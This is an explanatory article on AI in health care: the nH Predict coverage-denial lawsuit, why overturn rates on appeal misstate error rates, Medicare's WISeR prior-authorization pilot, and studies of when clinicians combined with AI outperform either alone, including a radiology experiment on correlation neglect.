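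UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health-services business, said that the lawsuit has no merit, that the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The court has not yet ruled on which account is right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim held that federal law blocks several of the state-law claims, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. The contract claim depends on whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions, as UnitedHealth's plan documents said they would.

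A magistrate judge then ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how much the company expected to save. The ruling, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), did not require the company to disclose the source code or the underlying data. It left open, for later in the case, whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

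The judge also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the program nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth started using both at once, so we can't tell how much of the increase the program caused.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may change, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) shows that in September it allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. In a separate suit over Cigna's claims tool PxDx, patients asked in October 2026 to represent a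 class of 3 million, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

HEALTH CARE un-covered traces the "90% error rate" often claimed for nH Predict on social media to the complaint, where it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. By those figures, patients appealed about two of every 1,000 denials, so the reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other 998 were wrong.

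Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole leave a similar gap. In 2023, insurers denied 3.2 million requests, and patients appealed about 12% of the denials. Insurers overturned nearly 82% of those they reconsidered, counting partial reversals. Out of 100 denials, then:

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| The patient appealed and won, at least in part | About 10 |
| The patient appealed and lost | About 2 |
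| Nobody appealed | About 88 |

Suppose that every reversal means the denial was wrong and every failed appeal means it was right. The unknown part is the 88 denials that nobody appealed. If all of them were right, 10% of denials were wrong. If all of them were wrong, the figure is 98%. With *a* for the share of denials that patients appeal and *r* for the overturn rate:

*a* × *r* ≤ share of denials that were wrong ≤ 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*)

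The 82% overturn rate is a poor estimate of the share of all denials that were wrong, because patients don't appeal at random. A patient with a strong case and a helpful doctor has more reason to appeal, which would make the estimate too high. But patients with good cases also give up, partly because insurers' letters are confusing. Mello and colleagues add that it is hard to tell why a predictive model's output supported a denial, which makes the denial harder to challenge.

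Even the lower figure of 10% depends on how reversals are interpreted. If the hospital left out the therapist's notes and sent them with the appeal, the first reviewer may have decided correctly on the file as it stood. The patient still went without authorization in the meantime, but the way to prevent that is for the hospital to send a more complete request, rather than to improve the model. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right either, because the insurer decides the first appeal.

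More recent figures don't remove the uncertainty. Insurers made nearly 53 million determinations in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. Mack's trade article *AI is coming to Medicare claims* (2026) reports that 7.7% were denied and that one in nine denials was appealed. At those rates, about 3.6 million denials would not have been tested on appeal.

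Overturn rates also vary widely by service. For admission to skilled nursing facilities, HHS OIG found that patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials and that insurers reversed 95% of those. By the same calculation, between 17% and 99% of the denials were wrong. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports an overturn rate of only 36% for long-term care hospitals. The rate for inpatient rehabilitation was 43%, and the American Hospital Association (AHA) notes that some rates there were as low as 14% or as high as 86%.

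The 95% figure is still a serious warning. When insurers reverse nearly every appealed denial, something is wrong with the first review, whether the fault lies with the reviewers, the software or the paperwork. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials for nursing facilities, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's.

But none of this measures nH Predict's accuracy. The inspector general's nursing-facility figures cover admission, while nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need care. NaviHealth also denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, but the Minnesota court accepted evidence that the company doesn't use nH Predict for either.

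Insurers can't find wrong approvals through appeals, because nobody appeals an approval. They have to re-review a sample of approvals to find those mistakes, and a sample of unappealed denials to find the mistakes there.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, rarely required prior authorization until January 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, then began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as skin substitutes and epidural steroid injections for pain. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors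 and delays*.

Six technology companies review the requests with AI, and a licensed clinician must make the final determination. In the program's words, the companies receive "a percentage of the savings associated with averted wasteful, inappropriate care" (quoted in Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*). If an injection cost $1,000 and a company's share were 10%, the company would earn $100 for a denial that stands and nothing for an approval.

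CMS has said it will penalize companies for inappropriate determinations or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026). Penalties for wrong decisions would counter the incentive to deny if CMS checks enough decisions. A penalty based on appeal rates is weaker, because a company can make many wrong denials and still have a low appeal rate if its patients are too ill or confused to appeal.

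Cohere Health, which reviews requests in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests there were approved on the first try. Both statements can be true, since people may have denied the other requests or sent them back for more documents. Automating approvals does little for those patients if their requests wait for weeks.

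Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first results on the use of care in a *JAMA* research letter in October 2026. They compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, before the pilot and during its first six months, and subtracted the change elsewhere to avoid crediting WISeR with a nationwide trend. Epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not yet need authorization. This makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall.

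Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorization, since WISeR introduced the two together. Some doctors may have stopped requesting the services because of the paperwork. To isolate the effect of AI, CMS could randomly assign requests to reviewers with or without AI and have independent clinicians check both sets of decisions.

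Speed was one of the pilot's main promises, but the early record is poor. In the first three months, CMS asked at least four of the six companies for information or corrective plans over problems that included late responses and technical failures, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained and TechTarget describes. CMS later ordered Virtix Health, the company in Washington state, to submit a corrective plan for missing its review deadlines, HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports.

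A hurried start may explain some of this. CMS announced WISeR in June 2025 and launched it about seven months later, and executives at some of the companies said they were still adding features in the spring. The delays affected both patients who eventually got treatment and those whose requests failed. CBS News describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each way for injections to treat his back pain. When he made the trip in February, he learned that he now needed approval first. He got the injection about a month later, a delay that a count of denials would not include.

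## Do a person and an AI together beat the better of the two?

A person and an AI together usually don't beat the better of the two if the AI is more accurate and the person decides after seeing its advice. Doctors with AI mostly do better than doctors without it, but in most experiments the AI alone would have done better than the pair. Pairs have outperformed both the doctor and the AI mainly where the doctors were at least as accurate as the AI. Researchers have also outperformed both by collecting their answers separately and combining them with a formula.

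### Corrections and spoiled answers

A person who reviews an AI's answers can correct the wrong ones and spoil the right ones. Suppose the AI errs on a share *e* of cases, the person corrects a share *c* of those errors, and the person spoils a share *w* of the AI's right answers. The pair beats the AI only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

If an AI errs on 2% of 1,000 cases, and a doctor corrects 60% of its errors but changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones, the doctor fixes 12 of the AI's 20 errors and introduces about 29 new ones. Together they get about 963 cases right, 17 fewer than the 980 the AI gets right alone.

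Even if the doctor corrected all 20 of the AI's errors, the pair would still do worse than the AI alone, because the doctor would change 29 right answers to wrong ones. If the doctor corrects 60% of the errors, the pair does worse than the AI alone once the doctor changes more than about 12 of the 980 right answers.

The same doctor would help a weaker AI. If the AI erred on 20% of cases, the doctor would fix 120 errors and spoil 24 right answers, raising the score from 800 to 896. At these rates, the doctor improves any AI that errs on more than about 4.8% of cases and harms any AI that errs less often. The hospital should still choose the better AI, since 963 is more than 896. In practice, *c* and *w* would also change, because the errors a better AI makes may be easier or harder for a doctor to spot.

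The formula weights all errors equally. If the 12 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 29 new errors led to unnecessary biopsies, a hospital could reasonably keep the doctor involved despite the lower score.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive similar conditions and give counts from seven clinical studies. The clinicians answered first, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. Five of the studies used a simulated AI. The last two columns below are calculated from the counts.

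| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
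| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% |

In the last three pairs, clinicians working with the AI did better than either alone, and the clinicians alone were slightly better than the AI. In the four pairs where working together did not beat both, the AI alone was better than the clinicians. The largest gain, for spinal X-rays, comes from the smallest study, which had only 288 decisions.

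Judging by Campagner and colleagues' counts, the failures came mostly from under-reliance, meaning that clinicians ignored the AI when it was right. In the knee MRI study, when radiologists started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they kept their own answer in 238 of 284 cases. Radiologists who started with the right answer gave it up for a wrong AI answer in only 21 of 223 cases. In the other three failures, clinicians who were wrong at first also rejected the AI's right answer more often than they accepted it. Campagner and colleagues explain the failures differently, as a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it.

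### The pooled evidence

The seven studies fit a pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they provide a baseline from before most trials of language models. The participants included doctors, students and online workers.

The analysis measures effects in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. The combinations did slightly worse than the better of the two sides (−0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than the person alone (+0.64). The combination beat both sides by 0.46 when the person was the better one, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

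The correction formula explains part of this split, since a better AI leaves a person fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override by mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another reason. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, and people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust advice about it.

Results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital. Combinations did worse on tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. Reading a scan for a tumor and deciding whether a claim meets the criteria are both tasks of the first kind. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. But a later reanalysis, *Fostering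 human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), found better results in experiments where participants learned the right answer after each case. Many of the older experiments may therefore have tested people who had no chance to find out when they could rely on the AI.

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 52 studies in clinical settings. It found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the two together rarely achieve full complementarity. Clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they had to commit to an answer first. This is at least consistent with the knee MRI results, where radiologists who had committed to a wrong answer mostly kept it.

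Junior clinicians also benefited more than senior ones, though this is a finding about augmentation only.

The advantage of showing everything at once may not hold for newer systems. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested PULSE, an AI agent, with physicians who worked either alongside it or in sequence with it. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in both arrangements. The physicians who worked alongside PULSE agreed with it less closely, so their gains probably didn't come from simply copying its answers.

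In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalyzed 8,723 readings from a chest X-ray study and a melanoma study, divided into six settings. They scored the probabilities that clinicians and models gave, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians without it but lower than the AI alone. Some of the clinicians' gains on chest X-rays were small enough to be due to chance, and the six results aren't independent because they come from only two studies. A hospital that checked only whether AI helped its doctors would have missed that the AI alone scored higher on this measure.

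A hospital that already uses such a system can't easily make the second comparison. As Khosravi and Huo point out, it sees only the results of the doctor and the AI working together. To find out what either would have done alone, it has to pay to have a doctor and the AI reread some cases separately.

### Two trials on the same six cases

Studies of language models use tasks that need more than a yes-or-no answer, so doctors might have more room to contribute. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this in late 2023 with 50 physicians and six unpublished written cases. All the physicians could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group had written an answer gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and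 the next steps.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated benefit was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial ruled out a large average benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The 92% became the best-known number from the trial, but it is a shaky comparison because it comes from three runs of the model on six cases. The researchers had also refined the prompt for those runs, while the physicians wrote their own. The physicians may therefore have received worse advice than the researchers did, or they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial didn't test either explanation.

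A follow-up by some of the same researchers changed how the doctors and the model worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave the same six cases to 70 clinicians, who worked with a version of GPT-4 customized by a long set of instructions. The clinician and the AI each analyzed the case. The system then generated a summary of where they agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each proposed diagnosis, and the clinician could question the system before giving a final answer. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other answered first and used the AI as a second opinion.

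| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians with AI as a second opinion | 82% |
| Clinicians with AI as a first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which is close to its median score of 89.5%.)

Both ways of working produced augmentation but not complementarity. The scores with AI help did not differ significantly from those of the AI alone, but this doesn't show that they were equal. The researchers graded only 30 answers from the AI alone and had designed the trial to detect differences of about 10 points between the two groups.

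Everett and colleagues credit the redesigned system for the improvement over the first trial, since the cases and scoring were the same and the model alone did about as well as before. That is plausible, but the clinicians in the second trial also had more experience with generative AI. The 75% baseline came from the second-opinion group's own first answers, so some of that group's gain may have come from having another chance to think.

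In the second-opinion group, the final diagnosis and next steps scored higher than the clinician's first answer in 52 cases and lower in 12. To beat the AI, they would also have to score higher than the AI's answer more often than they scored lower.

The trial also found that the AI's second opinion was often not independent of the clinician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI did. The AI was instructed to disregard the clinician's answer, but seeing it still influenced the output.

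### Four commercial X-ray tools

Some AI tools don't even help people diagnose more accurately than they would alone. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 study at the Technical University of Munich in which five radiologists read chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. Each radiologist read the cases once without AI and once with each of four commercial tools, with sessions at least two weeks apart to help them forget the earlier readings.

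None of the tools consistently made the radiologists more accurate. For fluid around the lungs and for lung nodules, some combinations of radiologist and tool were less accurate than the radiologist alone because they produced more false alarms. Three of the five radiologists read significantly faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four reported more confidence. Extra confidence without extra accuracy is concerning because a confident radiologist is less likely to ask a colleague.

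Although the study had many patients, it had only five readers, all with between one and six years of experience, and another five might have used the same tools differently. EMJ gives no score for the tools working alone, so the results bear on whether the tools helped the radiologists (augmentation) but not on whether the radiologists and tools together did better than either alone (complementarity). The results also don't separate the radiologists' responses to right advice from their responses to wrong advice. Other trials test this by giving wrong advice on purpose.

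### Combining answers by formula

The most encouraging results come from Zöller and colleagues, who gave 2,133 written cases to five language models. Software then combined the models' answers, which no doctor saw, with 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had already submitted for the same cases.

The software first matched every diagnosis to a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same answer. It then scored each diagnosis by dividing the weight of its source by the diagnosis's position on that source's list, so a first choice earned the full weight and a second choice half. Each model's weight depended on its accuracy on a separate set of cases, while every physician had the same weight. The software then added up the scores for each diagnosis and ranked the diagnoses by their totals.

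Suppose an AI has a weight of 1.0 and a physician 0.8. The AI lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second. The physician lists only the clot. Pneumonia scores 1.0, while the clot scores 0.5 from the AI and 0.8 from the physician, and its total of 1.3 moves it to the top. If the AI had not listed the clot, the clot would have scored 0.8 and come second. With these weights, the physician can't displace the AI's first choice with a diagnosis that the AI never listed, but can still add that diagnosis to the combined list.

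One physician combined with one model was more accurate than either alone, and larger groups did better still. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a group of five physicians included it 55% to 65% of the time, while one physician did so about a third of the time. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

Different errors cancel here because the vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so two wrong sources often name different diseases and their scores are split. When both sources are right, they name the same disease and their scores add up. Combining models with each other works less well because they agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially on wrong answers, and the formula strengthens any mistake they share.

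The size of the gain in a clinic today is uncertain. The best model gained least from adding physicians, and all five models are now several generations old, so current models may gain less. The platform's editors may also have favored instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues consider the gains they found a likely upper limit for clinical practice. A doctor would still have to decide what to do with even a good combined list. It is also uncertain how staff and patients would accept such a system, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*.

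### Why a formula can succeed where advice fails

A doctor who disagrees with an AI's advice has to judge between their own answer and the AI's. If they misread the scan, they are likely to judge the AI's answer by the same misreading. People can also misjudge how much an AI's opinion adds to what they already know, which the next section covers. The formula weights each source by its past accuracy, so it doesn't require deciding who is right in a particular case, and it isn't affected by the attachment a person can have to their first answer.

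The formula also combines answers that the physician and the AI reached independently. A physician who sees the AI's list first may drop a correct idea that isn't on it, and an AI that sees the physician's answer may repeat it, as GPT-4 often did in the follow-up trial. In either case, an answer that could have corrected the other side's mistake is lost before the two can be combined.

But a formula needs more than two bare answers to beat the better of the two. If one doctor and one AI each say yes or no, a vote weighted by overall accuracy always follows the more accurate one when they disagree, so it can only match that one's accuracy. Campagner and colleagues cite a more general proof that knowing each side's overall accuracy is generally not enough to beat both. Ranked lists help because a second choice can support someone else's first. Confidence ratings or a third opinion can also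 help.

Another option is to treat yes and no differently, for example by flagging a patient only when both the doctor and the AI do. Suppose each has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, their errors are independent, and 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. Each alone is right about 900 patients. The combined rule would be right about 972, because it would cut false alarms from 90 to 9. It would also miss 19 sick patients instead of 10. Measured by accuracy, this is clear complementarity, but for a dangerous disease the rule could be a worse way to screen.

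The same rule could apply to claims review, where an insurer might deny a request only if a reviewer and the AI separately conclude that it fails the criteria. That should reduce wrong denials but increase wrong approvals. It would work less well if the reviewer saw the AI's recommendation first, because their errors would no longer be independent. There is little research on how well claims reviewers and AI work together in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, found that most of the evidence was about interpreting diagnostic information, with less about administrative work.

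## Why can accurate AI advice make an expert's decision worse?

Accurate advice can make an expert's decision worse if it partly repeats what the expert has already seen and the expert treats it as new evidence. A radiologist and an AI reading the same chest X-ray may both react to the same shadow. If she treats the AI's score as an independent opinion, she counts that shadow twice. She may even become more suspicious after a score that should have reassured her.

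Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* and built a mathematical model of what went wrong. The paper has circulated since 2023 but had not completed peer review by 2025, when a list of working papers from MIT (2025) showed that *Econometrica* had asked for a revision.

### The experiment

The 227 radiologists read X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and about 60% had used AI tools before. For each patient, they estimated the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about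 the heart or the center of the chest).

Radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions and the clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. This gave four combinations: X-ray only, X-ray with AI, X-ray with history, and X-ray with both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each medical condition and had no access to the clinical history.

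The team ran the experiment in three ways:

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read |
|---|---|---|
| Separate patients | 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each condition, none of them twice |
| Repeated patients | 33 | 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| AI added afterwards | 35 | 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it |

Using separate patients avoids any problem with memory, but only the other two designs can show how one radiologist changes her mind about one patient. The two-week gaps seem to have prevented the memory problem, because radiologists moved toward the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

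For the reference standard, five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, read all 324 cases with the history. The team averaged their probabilities and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%.

### Better advice, no better decisions

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI's AUC was 0.85. Statistically combining the AI's score with the radiologist's own probability gave an AUC of 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy.

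The radiologists didn't achieve that gain. Without the AI or the history, their probabilities were on average 22.6 percentage points away from the reference standard, which was 0% or 100% for each finding. The history reduced this gap by 0.9 points. The AI increased it by 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

Seeing the AI's prediction moved the experts' own probabilities about 18% closer to it, so they weren't ignoring the AI. Few dismissed it as a tool, and only 16% said in a survey afterwards that it was inaccurate. Offering a randomly chosen group a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

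Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The radiologists' judgments improved when the AI gave a probability below 20%, a fairly confident prediction that the condition was absent, and got worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. The radiologists' own confidence mattered too. The AI helped those who had been unsure, but it harmed the judgments of those who had confidently, and more often than not correctly, judged the condition absent.

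In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyzed the data using 15 findings instead of two. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Those figures look high partly because many of the 15 findings are uncommon. Agarwal and colleagues found that 48% of individual radiologists improved with the AI on the two main findings.

### How to combine two opinions

A person who used the AI's predictions correctly would not do worse on average after seeing them, because she could ignore any that were uninformative. The harm in the middle range therefore means that the radiologists combined the evidence incorrectly. To identify the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

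The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The strength of the AI's evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how often patients with the disease get a particular score divided by how often patients without it do. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

new odds = odds from her own reading × likelihood ratio of the AI's score

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model then puts a weight on each part:

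log(new odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's score) + *d* × log(odds from her own reading)

If *b* and *d* both equal 1, and she uses the right likelihood ratio, this is Bayes' rule. If *b* is smaller than *d*, she gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading. This is a form of under-reliance that the paper calls automation neglect. If *b* is larger than *d*, she gives the AI too much weight, which is a form of over-reliance.

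She can also get the likelihood ratio itself wrong. She needs the ratio for patients whose X-rays look to her like this one, but it is much easier to think about the ratio for patients in general. The two are the same only if the AI's score is independent of her reading, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. Two readings of the same image usually aren't independent. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect, and economists also call it correlation neglect.

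In the simplest case, the expert counts the same evidence twice. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist and an AI each estimate a 60% chance that a particular patient has it, based on the same shadow. For patients in general, an AI estimate of 60% raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, a factor of 6. If the radiologist multiplies her own odds of 1.5 by 6, she gets 9, or a 90% probability. But if the AI used only evidence she had already considered, the probability should stay at 60%.

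### When a raised score should lower suspicion

Ignoring the overlap can also move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose again that the base rate is 20% and her estimate is 60%, but the AI's estimate is now 30%. The table shows invented numbers for 1,000 patients.

| Group | With disease | Without disease | Share with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 800 | 20% |
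| The AI says 30% | 24 | 56 | 30% |
| The radiologist says 60% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| The radiologist says 60% and the AI says 30% | 6 | 8 | 43% |

Among all patients, the AI gives a score of 30% to 24 of the 200 with the disease (12%) and 56 of the 800 without it (7%). The likelihood ratio is 12/7, or about 1.7, so taken alone the score is mild evidence for disease. The radiologist multiplies her odds of 1.5 by 1.7 to get about 2.6, which raises her estimate from 60% to 72%.

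But she has already seen something suspicious on this X-ray. Of every 100 patients to whom she would give a 60% chance of disease, 60 have it and 40 don't. The AI gives a score of 30% to 6 of the 60 (10%) and 8 of the 40 (20%), so the ratio is now 0.5. A score of 30% is high for an average patient but low for an X-ray that looks like this, which suggests the shadow may be harmless. Her odds should fall from 1.5 to 0.75, a probability of 43%.

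If she diagnoses disease whenever she thinks its probability is above 50%, she now makes the wrong decision, because disease is less likely than not given all the evidence she has. She would have made the same decision without the AI, but the advice made her more confident in it when it should have changed her mind.

Advice can also turn a good decision into a bad one. Suppose she starts at 40% and would decide against disease on her own. The AI again says 30%. If the ratio for X-rays like this one is also 0.5, the right answer is 25%. But she uses 1.7 instead, reaches 53%, and switches to a diagnosis of disease.

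### Why underweighting alone does no harm

A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight, but knows what its score means for this X-ray, loses some of the benefit but does not end up worse off than she would be without the AI. In the model, this is the case where *d* = 1, *b* is between 0 and 1, and she uses the right likelihood ratio. Her probability moves toward the correct one but stops short of it.

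Suppose she starts at 40% and the AI's score has a true ratio of 10, which makes the correct probability 87%. With *b* at 0.26, she reaches only 55%, but that is still above 50%, so she makes the right decision. If the true ratio is 3, the correct probability is 67% and she reaches only 47%. She keeps her original decision, so the advice is wasted, but she is no worse off than without it. Whenever she does cross 50%, the correct probability is even farther past it, so changing her decision is always an improvement.

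Giving the AI too much weight has no such protection, because she can go past the right answer and cross a line she should have stopped short of. Neglecting the overlap is also unsafe, whatever the weights. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if she neglects it, and *b* and *d* are positive, some combinations of her reading and the AI's score will leave her worse off with the advice. When neglecting the overlap moves her in the wrong direction, a low weight on the AI only makes the move smaller.

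The proof that underweighting is harmless requires *d* to be exactly 1. If *d* is lower, the expert gives her own evidence less weight once she sees the AI's score, and her probability moves toward 50%. Suppose she recommends follow-up above 33%, because she considers a missed disease twice as bad as a false alarm. With *d* at 0.88, an AI score that carried no information would move her from 32% to 34%, and she would order an unnecessary follow-up. This effect is small compared with that of neglected overlap.

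### What the radiologists seem to have done

To estimate the weights, the team needed to know what an ideal reader would have concluded from each radiologist's reading and each AI score. It trained a machine-learning model to predict the expert panel's answer from both, and then compared the prediction with what the radiologist said after seeing the AI. Only the two designs with repeated readings could supply the data. The team fitted three versions of the formula:

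| Assumption about the radiologist | *b* | *d* | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the overlap with the AI | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allows for the overlap on the condition in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allows for the overlap, using readings of the patient's other conditions too | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fits far better than the two alternatives, and statistical tests reject both in its favor. By its estimates, radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight that Bayes' rule would give it, and gave their own reading nearly full weight. They therefore underweighted the AI's evidence and also ignored how much it overlapped with their own.

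The clearest sign of neglected overlap is that radiologists raised their probabilities on average after seeing AI scores between 20% and 60%, when an ideal reader would have lowered them. The expert panel judged the two main findings present about 15% of the time, so these scores were above the base rate, like the 30% in the example. A model with underweighting alone can't reproduce the increase, because its probabilities always move in the same direction as the ideal reader's.

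The team also sorted the readings by what the theory predicts. In 25% of them, the score taken alone pointed in the right direction and was no stronger than it should have been, and the AI reduced the radiologists' error by 9.5 points. In 52%, the direction was right but the evidence looked stronger than it was, and error rose by 3.2 points. In the remaining 22.5%, the score taken alone pointed in the wrong direction, and error rose by 4.2 points. Weighted by their shares, these effects nearly cancel out, which is why the average result was flat. The fitted model predicts the right sign for each group but much smaller effects than those observed, so it only partly explains the results.

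On average, the radiologists lowered their probability estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This is evidence against the rival explanation that they fear missing something and report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's, because that would explain only the upward revisions.

The evidence for underweighting is weaker than the evidence for neglected overlap. The main estimates take the radiologists' stated probabilities at face value. When the team first adjusted those probabilities to match how often the expert panel found the condition, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading, so there was barely any relative underweighting. The model that ignores the overlap still fitted best. The team had preregistered the two findings it would focus on, but not its method for estimating and comparing these models.

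If radiologists make both mistakes, correcting only one could make their decisions worse. In the example, the radiologist who starts at 40% moves to about 45% with the estimated weights, and her decision doesn't change. If she gave the AI full weight but still neglected the overlap, she would move to 53% and make the wrong decision. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, where too little trust can compensate for neglected overlap. Telling radiologists to trust an accurate AI more could therefore lower their accuracy, unless they also learn what its scores mean for the kind of image in front of them. A later section covers training and displays that might teach this.

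### The radiologist or the AI, but seldom both

Because the radiologists used the advice badly, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether a hospital should show it to them. For each case, the AI could decide alone, the radiologist could decide alone, or the radiologist could decide with the AI's prediction. The researchers used a rule based on the AI's score to choose among these options, weighing the expected errors against the radiologist's time, which they priced at $10 a case. They didn't know what a missed diagnosis costs society, so they worked out the rule for a range of values.

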